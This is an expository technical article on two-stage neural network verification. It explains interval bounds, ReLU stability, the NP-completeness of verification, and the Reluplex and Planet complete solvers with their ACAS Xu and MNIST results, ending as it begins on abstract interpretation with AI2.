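# Two-stage neural network verification: fast over-approximation first, complete solvers on the cases left unknown

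## The verification question and the three possible answers

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required for every input in a given region. The region might contain all images that differ slightly from one photograph, or all the positions and speeds at which a second aircraft could approach. Verifiers fall into two families. Fast ones such as DeepPoly (2019) compute a set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce for inputs in the region. The set usually contains other values too, so a fast verifier can fail to prove a property that holds. Slower ones such as Reluplex and Planet (both 2017) work through the network's possible cases and always reach an answer if they have enough time, but the time needed can be impractically long. The two-stage approach runs a fast verifier on every problem, then a slow one on those left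 undecided.

### The network and the property

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer takes the vector z of values from the layer before it and computes

z′ = ReLU(Wz + b),

where the matrix W holds the layer's weights and the vector b its biases. Training sets both, and they stay fixed afterwards. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which acts on each entry of the vector separately. The last layer usually leaves it out. In an image classifier the input x lists the pixel values, the output f(x) has one score for each label, and the label with the highest score wins.

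Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, state the verification problem in its general form. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the verifier has to show that

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y.

The most common property of this kind is local robustness. Take an image x₀ with the correct label t. X is the set of all images in which every pixel lies within a distance ε of the same pixel in x₀, and Y is the set of outputs in which label t has the highest score. It is convenient to fold the output condition into a single number, the margin

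m(x) = the smallest value of fₜ(x) − fₖ(x) over all labels k ≠ t.

The network is robust at x₀ exactly when the minimum of the margin m(x) over X is positive, so verification is a minimisation problem. A single x in X with m(x) ≤ 0 disproves robustness.

Other properties fit the same form. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruding aircraft is far enough away. Here X is a set of ranges for distances, angles and speeds.

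Researchers count each such question separately in experiments. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One classifier, 100 images and one value of ε therefore make 100 instances. A proof for one instance covers only the neighbourhood of that instance's image.

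### Why test inputs cannot prove it

X contains infinitely many points, so testing a finite sample leaves gaps. Testing only the extreme images, in which every pixel is at one end of its range, does not help much either. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴ such corners, about 10²³⁶, and the worst point may also lie in the interior. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks for which checking the corners is enough, but they had to design the margin to be a concave function of the input, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

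### ReLU phases and the 2ⁿ cases

A proof has to use the structure of the network, in particular the fact that each ReLU consists of two linear pieces. A ReLU returns its input unchanged when the input is positive (the active phase) and returns 0 when the input is negative (the inactive phase). Once the phase of every unit is fixed, the network is one linear function on the part of X where those phases occur, and a linear programming solver can find the smallest margin there efficiently. The difficulty comes from units that change phase inside X.

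Many do not. Let l and u be a lower and an upper bound on the value that enters a unit as x ranges over X. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, distinguish three situations:

| Bounds on the unit's input | Name | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | stably active | replace the unit by its input |
| u ≤ 0 | stably inactive | replace the unit by 0 |
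| l < 0 < u | unstable | consider both phases |

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) points out that the exact range of a unit's input is difficult to compute. Verifiers therefore use bounds that are easier to compute but may be too wide. They treat a unit as unstable unless they can show that it is stable, so tighter bounds leave fewer units classed as unstable.

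A network with n unstable units has 2ⁿ possible combinations of phases, and each gives a separate linear problem. Ten units give 1,024 problems and twenty give about a million. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and if all of them were unstable the count would be 2³⁰⁰, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. This is an upper limit because some combinations are impossible. For example, if one unit receives x and another receives x − 1, the second cannot be active while the first is inactive. Still, Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so a method that was fast on every instance would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

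Verification is feasible in practice because n can be far smaller than the total number of ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues examined an MNIST classifier with 48,064 ReLUs and found that, for ε = 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an average of only 312 were possibly unstable. They also compared two classifiers that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. The first had 121 possibly unstable units on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the second had 546 and took 136 seconds. Network size cannot explain this difference in time, since both classifiers had the same number of units. The unstable units do not explain all of it either, because the second classifier also left more rival labels to rule out.

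### Interval arithmetic on a small neuron

The simplest way to compute l and u is interval arithmetic. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a network that has two inputs, x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(2x + 3y). The smallest value of 2x + 3y is 2·4 + 3·1 = 11 and the largest is 2·6 + 3·5 = 27, so the interval is [11, 27] and the neuron is stably active. If a weight is negative, the upper end of that input's range gives the minimum and the lower end gives the maximum. A second hidden neuron computes ReLU(x + y), and the interval for x + y is [5, 11]. Both intervals are exact, as they always are in the first layer when the inputs vary independently.

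The error arises one layer later, at the output neuron, which subtracts the second value from the first. Interval arithmetic gives [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22]. But since both hidden units are active, the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which ranges over [6, 16]. An output of 22 would require x = 6 and y = 5 in the first neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two neurons' values as independent, even though they share the same inputs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses the word "non-relational" for this defect.

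The interval [0, 22] is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every value the output can take and some that it cannot. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 20. The property holds with room to spare, but [0, 22] does not prove it because the interval extends past 20. Splitting the range of y at 3 and repeating the calculation on each half gives [2, 16] and [6, 20]. Both are within the limit, so the property is proved. The split doubles the work but gives tighter bounds, and complete verifiers take this trade-off much further.

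Applying this calculation layer by layer is called interval bound propagation, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) ranks it as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation. Its bounds can be loose even for tiny networks. In an example from *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), two output neurons always return the same number between 0 and 1, but the intervals allow any pair of numbers in that range.

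### Soundness, completeness and the verdicts

A verifier can return one of three verdicts: proved, refuted with a counterexample, or unknown. The terms for these verdicts vary, sometimes confusingly. Many tools reverse the question and look for an input that breaks the property, so in VNN-COMP "unsat" (no such input exists) means proved and "sat" means refuted.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require soundness of all formal methods, for any kind of software. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

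Over-approximation is sound but incomplete. If the enlarged set of outputs lies inside Y, so does the true set, and the proof is valid. If the enlarged set extends outside Y, the values outside may be real outputs or artefacts like the 22 above. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the true minimum margin. A positive bound proves the property. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that a negative bound doesn't determine the sign of the true minimum. The correct verdict is then "unknown", because a tool that reported a violation would raise false alarms.

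To refute a property, a tool must produce an input that violates it, and anyone can check that input by running the network once. The VNN-COMP organisers do this with every counterexample they receive, and when two tools disagree, they place the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation. There is no equally quick way to check a claim of "proved". Because a wrong verdict is much worse than none, the 2026 scoring awarded 10 points for a correct proof or refutation and 0 for "unknown" or a timeout, but deducted 150 for an incorrect result.

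A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. Tjeng and colleagues observe that under a time limit it behaves like an incomplete verifier and resolves only a fraction of its instances. It returns "unknown" for the rest, which can include instances that an incomplete verifier solves. On one MNIST network with just 500 ReLUs, their complete verifier reached its 1,200-second limit on 372 images that an earlier incomplete verifier had proved robust. More time can turn a complete verifier's "unknown" into an answer, whereas a single fixed over-approximation gives the same result regardless of the time allowed.

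### Attacks and the upper limit

A gradient-based attack can often find a counterexample with much less computation than a verifier. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack starts from a point in X, computes how the margin changes with each pixel, and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the margin. If the step leaves X, the attack moves the point back to the nearest point in X. It repeats this process, often from several starting points. If the margin reaches zero or less, the attack has refuted the property. Troxell and colleagues note that attacks often expose non-robust instances quickly, which leaves difficult robust instances as the hard part of verification.

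An attack that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists, since it may have stopped at a point where no small step helps while a counterexample lies elsewhere. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created such cases deliberately in *SoundnessBench*. To catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof, they trained 26 networks with a total of 206 planted counterexamples that attacks do not find. Attacks also miss counterexamples that nobody planted. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues report that PGD found misclassified images for 39.22% of the test set. Their complete verifier found them for 48.98%, almost ten percentage points more, and proved the remainder robust.

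Attacks nevertheless yield a useful number. If an attack succeeds on a fraction E of the instances, then at most 1 − E can be robust, and no sound verifier can prove more than that. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, write this as a bracket:

share proved ≤ share truly robust ≤ 1 − E.

A stronger attack lowers the upper bound on the share of inputs that are robust, and a better verifier raises the lower bound. In an introductory example on MNIST, at most 48% of the inputs could be robust and two incomplete verifiers together proved 36% robust, leaving 12% undecided.

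### The two-stage procedure

The same example shows why running verifiers in sequence is legitimate. An instance counts as proved as soon as one sound verifier has proved it, whatever the others return. The expensive verifier can therefore skip everything that the cheap one has settled, and in this case the total time fell from 156 minutes with the expensive verifier alone to 72 minutes with both. With a complete solver in second place, the procedure is as follows:

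1. Run a gradient-based attack. If it finds a counterexample, record the instance as refuted. This step is optional, though many verifiers include it.
2. Run a fast, incomplete verifier on every instance that is still open. If its over-approximation lies inside the set of acceptable outputs, record the instance as proved. This is the first stage.
3. Pass each remaining instance to a complete solver with a time limit, where possible together with the bounds from step 2, which show the solver which ReLUs are stable. Record the instance as proved or refuted if the solver finishes. This is the second stage.
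4. Record as unknown every instance on which the solver ran out of time. Their percentage of all instances is the unresolved share after the second stage.

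## 2017: complete verification with Reluplex and Planet

The second stage needs a complete solver, and before 2017 no complete solver could handle a ReLU network with more than a few dozen units. Reluplex and Planet, both from that year, could handle larger networks. Each adapts a general method of logical search to the two linear pieces of the ReLU.

### Why general SMT solvers failed

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers already existed and were the obvious tool for the job. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. Within it, a SAT solver chooses which of the formula's yes-or-no statements to make true, and an arithmetic solver checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together. If they cannot, the SAT solver backtracks and tries another combination. To verify a network, one writes a formula stating that the input lies in X, every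 layer computes what it should, and the output violates the property. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

The weighted sums in a network are easy to handle because they are linear equations. The ReLUs are harder because the formula has to describe d = ReLU(c) as a choice: either c ≥ 0 and d = c, or c < 0 and d = 0. Until the SAT solver picks one of these phases, the arithmetic solver has no constraint relating d to c, so it rarely detects a contradiction before the SAT solver has made most of the choices. The search then comes close to enumerating all 2ⁿ combinations of phases for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues observe that this worst case does occur in practice.

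*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), which introduced Planet, reports that earlier attempts had handled only very small networks. Pulina and Tacchella verified networks of 6 nodes in 2010, and a later group found 26 nodes challenging even with a state-of-the-art solver. Both groups used smooth activation functions, but switching to ReLUs was not enough to make large networks practical to verify. Katz and colleagues tested general solvers on two of the 300-ReLU ACAS Xu networks, using eight simple questions of the form "can this output reach the value c?" and allowing four hours per question. The correct answer was always yes. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none, while Yices and MathSat answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that received the ReLUs in a mixed-integer encoding, answered three in about a second each and timed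 out on the other five. According to its logs, it was fast whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and ran out of time whenever it could not. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds each.

Katz and colleagues also blame exact arithmetic for the SMT solvers' poor results. The solvers usually compute with fractions to avoid rounding, which is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic.

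### NP-completeness

Better engineering cannot remove the difficulty altogether. An appendix to the Reluplex paper states that, given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies the input constraints and produces an output that satisfies the output constraints. If the output constraints describe a violation, this is the question of whether a counterexample exists.

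The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the problem 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and three kinds of building block:

- A negated variable becomes 1 − x.
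- A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The ReLU caps the sum, so a clause with three true entries counts no more than a clause with one.
- The output adds up the values of all n clauses. It equals n exactly when every clause holds.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) illustrates this with the formula (X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃). If X₁ and X₂ are true and the others false, every clause has the value 1 and the output is 3. If all four variables are false, the first clause has the value 0 and the output is 2. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can reach 3 could therefore quickly decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

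There is a complication, because a network's inputs are real numbers. If every input is ½, then every clause has entries that add up to 1½, every clause has the value 1, and the network accepts any formula at all, including those that no truth values satisfy. Katz and colleagues tried to force each input close to 0 or 1 by computing max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange found that this does not work. At x = 2ε, for example, both terms are 0, which the requirement allows, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. Their replacement computes

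max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. The longer journal version that Katz and colleagues published in February 2022 repairs the same step in a different way.

NP-completeness also requires that every yes answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself, which leaves open whether a counterexample with a reasonable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the phases of the ReLUs as evidence. Once the phases are known, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time and, if it has any solution, has one of manageable size. The theorem therefore stands, although its first proof had gaps in the arguments for both NP-hardness and membership in NP.

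Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs and linear units the network has. Most other restrictions do not help. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. These results all concern the worst case. A solver may do far better on trained networks, which need not resemble a network built to encode a logic puzzle.

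### Reluplex

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex decides whether a set of linear equations has a solution in which every variable stays within given lower and upper bounds. It keeps a current value for each variable. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of others, called non-basic. The equations always hold, because simplex recalculates the basic variables whenever a non-basic one changes, but some variables may be outside their bounds. Two operations repair this:

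- An update changes a non-basic variable so that it returns to its bounds.
- A pivot deals with a basic variable, which simplex cannot change directly. It solves the variable's equation for a non-basic variable that still has room to move and swaps the roles of the two. An update can then follow.

Simplex stops with a solution when every variable is within its bounds. It stops with a proof that no solution exists when some variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can move in the direction needed to bring it back.

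To fit a ReLU into this scheme, Katz and colleagues represent each unit by a pair of variables. The backward-facing variable vᵇ is the weighted sum that arrives from the previous layer, and the forward-facing variable vᶠ is the value that goes on to the next layer. Linear equations connect vᵇ to the layer before and vᶠ to the layer after. The condition vᶠ = max(0, vᵇ) is not linear, so Reluplex keeps it in a separate list and allows it to be false for a while, just as simplex allows variables to be out of bounds for a while. The search then goes as follows:

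1. Repair all variables that are out of bounds, using simplex. If this is impossible, the current branch contains no counterexample.
2. Look for a pair in which vᶠ differs from max(0, vᵇ). If there is none, the current values describe a real run of the network, and the input is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise repair one such pair by changing vᵇ or vᶠ to match the other, with a pivot first if necessary. This may push other variables out of bounds, so return to step 1.
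4. If the same pair has needed repair five times, split on it. One branch assumes vᵇ ≥ 0 and the other vᵇ ≤ 0, and the search examines both.

Repairs alone might repeat forever. The limit in step 4 prevents this, because a unit whose phase is fixed needs no further split, and once all phases are fixed only an ordinary simplex problem remains, so the method is complete. The limit of five was chosen by experiment. The method delays splitting so that it splits only on units that keep needing repair, whereas a general SMT solver tends to split on all of them.

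### A small example

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network with one input x, one output y and two hidden units, p and q. Unit p receives x and unit q receives −x, and the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. It can, but Reluplex has to establish this from the equations pᵇ = x, qᵇ = −x and y = pᶠ − qᶠ. It adds a variable to each equation for the difference between the two sides and sets both of the variable's bounds to 0, so that the variable is out of bounds whenever the equation fails.

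| Step | x | pᵇ | pᶠ | qᵇ | qᶠ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = pᶠ − qᶠ fails |
| Raise pᶠ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | pᶠ = ReLU(pᵇ) fails |
| Raise pᵇ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | pᵇ = x fails |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | qᵇ = −x fails |
| Lower qᵇ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

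(The output equation printed in the paper adds qᶠ instead of subtracting it. That would give |x|, which agrees with x on this range, and the steps come out the same.)

In effect, the search works backwards from the desired output to an input that produces it. Reluplex found the answer without splitting on either unit, while a solver that enumerated the four possible combinations of phases would have had to fix both.

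### Bound tightening and backtracking

When no counterexample exists, repairs cannot succeed and Reluplex has to rule out every branch. Tighter bounds make this feasible. Each equation in the current simplex system expresses one variable in terms of others, so the interval arithmetic of the previous section gives new bounds for that variable. Pivots rewrite these equations during the search, so a variable's bounds can tighten further. Once the bounds on some vᵇ show that its unit is stable, Reluplex removes the unit from the list of ReLUs.

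A split gives one unit a new bound, which affects other units and leads to a chain of such deductions. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined all the rest. For a network with 300 ReLUs, that means roughly 30 nested decisions instead of 300.

If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the current combination of phases is impossible. Reluplex then identifies the responsible split. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once, without trying their alternatives. SAT solvers have long used this technique, called conflict analysis.

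### The ACAS Xu results

The main experiment used 45 networks that the developers of ACAS Xu had built as a possible replacement for the system's original lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics, while the networks together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and it has six hidden layers with 50 ReLUs each. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

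Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on just one. The times below are totals for the runs that finished.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and slow: score of "clear" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
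| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
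| 9. Intruder nearby, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away, previously "strong left": "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

That makes 171 instances, of which Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left 5 (2.9%) unresolved. The paper gives no time limit for this experiment, and one of the proofs took more than two days, so the low percentage is partly due to how long Reluplex was allowed to run.

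Reluplex made very few splits compared with the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases. For property 1, it made about 37,000 splits per proved network, and its deepest search, for property 8, had at most 69 nested splits. Property 7 was harder because it covers nearly the whole range of inputs, so the initial bounds are wide and few units are stable.

The counterexamples needed interpretation. The 35 found for property 2 showed a bias towards repeating the previous advice, which the researchers judged acceptable. The one for property 8 was a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the team planned to retrain the network.

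In a smaller experiment, Katz and colleagues measured how verification time depends on the size of the region. They tested one network for local robustness at five distances from each of five inputs. Around one input, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. A region ten times as wide took more than 2,000 times as long.

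The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for later verifiers, including Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. Reluplex also remained in use. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the fully connected layers of an image classifier.

### Planet and the triangle relaxation

Planet fixes phases from the start and never works with a broken ReLU. A SAT solver chooses the phases one by one, and a linear program checks whether the choices so far are compatible with each other and with a violation of the property. Ordinary SMT solvers work similarly, but they had failed because their arithmetic part had no information about units without a phase. Ehlers added this information as an over-approximation.

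Consider an unstable unit with input c and output d, and suppose that c lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u. The true graph of d = ReLU(c) is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). Three linear inequalities enclose it:

- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ c
- d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

The last inequality bounds the output from above by the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. Together the inequalities describe a triangle, which researchers call the triangle relaxation. No smaller convex set contains the graph, but the triangle still includes false values. With l = −4 and u = 4, for example, it allows any output from 0 to 2 for an input of 0, although the true output is 0. The triangle's area is −lu/2, so halving both bounds reduces it to a quarter, which is why good bounds matter so much to every method that uses the relaxation.

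*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses a small network to show what the third inequality contributes. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. One hidden unit computes a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the other computes b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and the output is y = −a − b. The task is to prove that y is always greater than −5. Interval arithmetic bounds a and b by 4 each, which gives only y ≥ −8. The sum c = x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so the third inequality gives a ≤ (c + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−c + 4)/2. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, which proves the property without any search. (The paper prints −3 as the refined bound, but the inputs x₁ = x₂ = 2 give an output of exactly −4.) The triangle succeeds here because it links each unit's output to its input, and so links the two units to each other.

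Planet computes its first bounds l and u with interval arithmetic. It then builds a linear program from the network's equations, the triangles and the violated property, and uses it to minimise and maximise each unit's value in turn. The new bounds are usually tighter and yield smaller triangles, so Planet repeats the process until the improvements become small. Because the program includes the violated property, the bounds need to hold only for possible counterexamples, which makes them tighter still.

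### How Planet searches

After this preparation, the SAT solver starts choosing phases. Before each new choice, Planet solves a linear program for the choices made so far. The program encodes a unit with a fixed phase exactly, with d = c and c ≥ 0 if the unit is active, or d = 0 and c ≤ 0 if it is inactive. For every other unstable unit, it uses the triangle relaxation.

If this program has no solution, no way of fixing the remaining phases can lead to a counterexample, because the triangles allow everything the network can do. When k of the n phases are fixed, one infeasible linear program therefore rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations. If the program does have a solution, it may be one that the triangles allow but the network cannot produce, so Planet continues fixing phases. A solution is certain to be a real counterexample only when every phase is fixed and no triangle remains.

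Planet is therefore a complete verifier that depends on an incomplete one. At each step of its search, it runs the same kind of check that a fast verifier runs once, and the result is either "proved" or "unknown". The search resolves the unknown cases and guarantees an answer eventually, but the over-approximation determines how much searching is necessary.

Three further techniques reduce the number of linear programs. When a combination of phases fails, the SAT solver records a conflict clause, a rule that forbids that combination. Shorter rules exclude more combinations. In a network with 100 unstable units, a rule about 20 phases excludes 2⁸⁰ combinations, but if only 5 of those phases caused the failure, a rule about those 5 excludes 2⁹⁵. Planet looks for such a smaller set by elastic filtering, an algorithm from 1991. It loosens the constraint for each chosen phase with a slack variable,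 so that c ≤ 0 becomes c − s ≤ 0, and uses the linear programming solver to minimize the total slack. The phase that needs the most slack is likely to be part of the conflict, so Planet makes its constraint strict again and re-solves the program. Once the program becomes infeasible, the phases with strict constraints are enough to explain the conflict, and Planet leaves the others out of the rule.

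Planet also infers phases without a linear program. After each choice, it passes the new bounds through the network by interval arithmetic, which takes time proportional to the network's size. In Ehlers's example, two ReLUs feed a max-pooling node, which outputs the largest of its inputs. The bounds show that the second ReLU outputs at least 0.1. If the SAT solver makes the first ReLU inactive, its output is 0, so the pooling node must take its value from the second, and the solver does not have to guess that phase.

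Finally, when a linear program has a solution, Planet looks for one in which the outputs of the undecided ReLUs are as small as possible. If any of these outputs are still positive, at least one undecided unit must be active, and Planet adds this as another rule for the SAT solver.

### Planet's two case studies

Ehlers tested Planet on a laptop, with two networks of his own. The first predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, from six numbers describing their positions and movements. It has 40 linear nodes, a max-pooling layer, 19 ReLUs and two output nodes, which are also ReLUs. For each of 100 example situations, he used binary search between 0 and 0.05 to look for the largest ε within which the prediction stays the same. This produced 500 instances, each with a time limit of one hour.

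Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical on these instances when given only the plain encoding. When Ehlers added Planet's triangle constraints to their input, Yices became much faster, though still slower than Planet, and Gurobi slightly overtook Planet on most instances. He attributes Gurobi's lead to its heavily optimised code, whereas Planet used a slower, free library to solve its linear programs. The comparison suggests that the over-approximation contributed more to the speedup than the specialised search did.

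The second network recognises MNIST digits with 95.05% accuracy. It has a convolutional layer, 48 max-pooling nodes with 16 inputs each, and 18 ReLUs, which allows 2²¹⁰ combinations of phases. Ehlers posed seven questions with a limit of four hours, and Planet answered five.

| Question | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an image that scores at least 20 points higher as a 2 than as any other digit? | yes | 4 min 25 s |
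| The same with 30 points | yes | 32 min 35 s |
| The same with 35 points | unknown | over 4 h |
| The same with 50 points | no | 4 min 41 s |
| Can changes of up to 8% per pixel turn a certain 3 into a 4? | no | 1 min 47 s |
| The same with 12% | unknown | over 4 h |
| Can smooth noise, with differences of at most 5% between neighbouring pixels, do so? | no | 9 min 2 s |

The first four rows show a pattern that recurs throughout the field. Solvers quickly settle questions with a clear answer, whether yes or no, and take longer near the threshold where the answer changes. The results in the last three rows establish less than full local robustness, since they consider only one wrong label and leave the pixels near the border unchanged.

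### Reluplex and Planet compared

The two papers used different networks, so their results say little about which tool is better. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, supplied a direct comparison. They showed that both tools are forms of branch and bound, a general scheme that splits a problem into subproblems, computes a bound for each and splits further only where the bound is inconclusive. Both split in the same way, by fixing the phase of one ReLU. They differ in most other respects:

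| | Reluplex | Planet |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on an unstable unit's output | d ≤ u | d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l) |
| Next unit to split | one that has needed repair repeatedly | no rule specific to networks |
| Counterexample found | as soon as no ReLU is broken | only when every phase is fixed |
| Average time per subproblem | 0.30 s | 0.0015 s |

Planet's limit is tighter. In the example with y = −a − b, Reluplex's limit allows a = 1 and b = 4, which gives y = −5, so Reluplex cannot rule out a violation immediately. It has to make repairs and eventually split into cases. One split is enough, because if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the second unit is inactive and y ≥ −4, and the other case is symmetrical.

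Reluplex outperformed Planet on the ACAS Xu networks, even though Planet uses a tighter relaxation. Bunel and colleagues ran both on 188 instances with a limit of two hours each. Reluplex solved 79.26%, more than any other existing tool. It left 20.74% unresolved, compared with 2.9% in the original experiment, which used a slightly different set of instances and let some runs continue for days. Planet solved none of the instances in which the property was false. This fits its design, since it cannot find a counterexample until it has fixed the last phase.

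Planet's other weakness is that it builds its triangles only once, before the search. A split narrows the ranges of many units, but the triangles keep their original size. Bunel and colleagues wrote a variant with the same splits and the same triangle relaxation that recalculates all the bounds for every subproblem. It did much better than Planet, although each subproblem took about a thousand times as long. Their best method, BaBSB, also recalculates the bounds but splits the ranges of the inputs instead of the ReLUs, and picks the input whose split is expected to bring the greatest improvement. It solved 98.40% of the instances within one hour. Part of the new methods' advantage came from a faster linear programming library, which the two older tools did not use.

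These results did not carry over directly to image classifiers. Bunel and colleagues also tested convolutional MNIST networks with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, starting with instances that a mixed-integer solver had finished within 100 seconds. Under the same limit, Reluplex, Planet and the variant that recalculates every bound timed out on all of them. Splitting the inputs works poorly with 784 pixels, and solving the linear programs becomes a bottleneck. Even with the faster library, one program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network and more than 2 seconds on the larger, so fewer than 50 could be solved on the larger network in 100 seconds.

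## 2018 to 2019: fast over-approximation and DeepPoly

In 2018 and 2019, several groups found ways to bound every neuron using little more than additions and multiplications, instead of Planet's slow linear programs. Their verifiers are incomplete but can handle networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs, which makes them suitable for the first stage.

### AI2 and abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is a theory from the 1970s for analysing computer programs. The analysis runs a program on a description of a set of inputs rather than on a single input. The kind of description allowed, such as "one interval per variable", is called the abstract domain. Each instruction has an abstract transformer, which takes a description of the values before the instruction and returns a description of the values after it. A transformer is sound if the description it returns covers every possible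 value, and any sequence of sound transformers is also sound. A neural network has only a few types of layer, so a few transformers are enough to analyse it.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018) applied the theory to neural networks, using several domains. The box domain is the interval arithmetic of the first section. The polyhedra domain allows any set of linear constraints, which makes it precise, but the number of constraints can grow exponentially. Zonotopes, a restricted kind of polyhedron, fall between the two in precision and in the computation they need.

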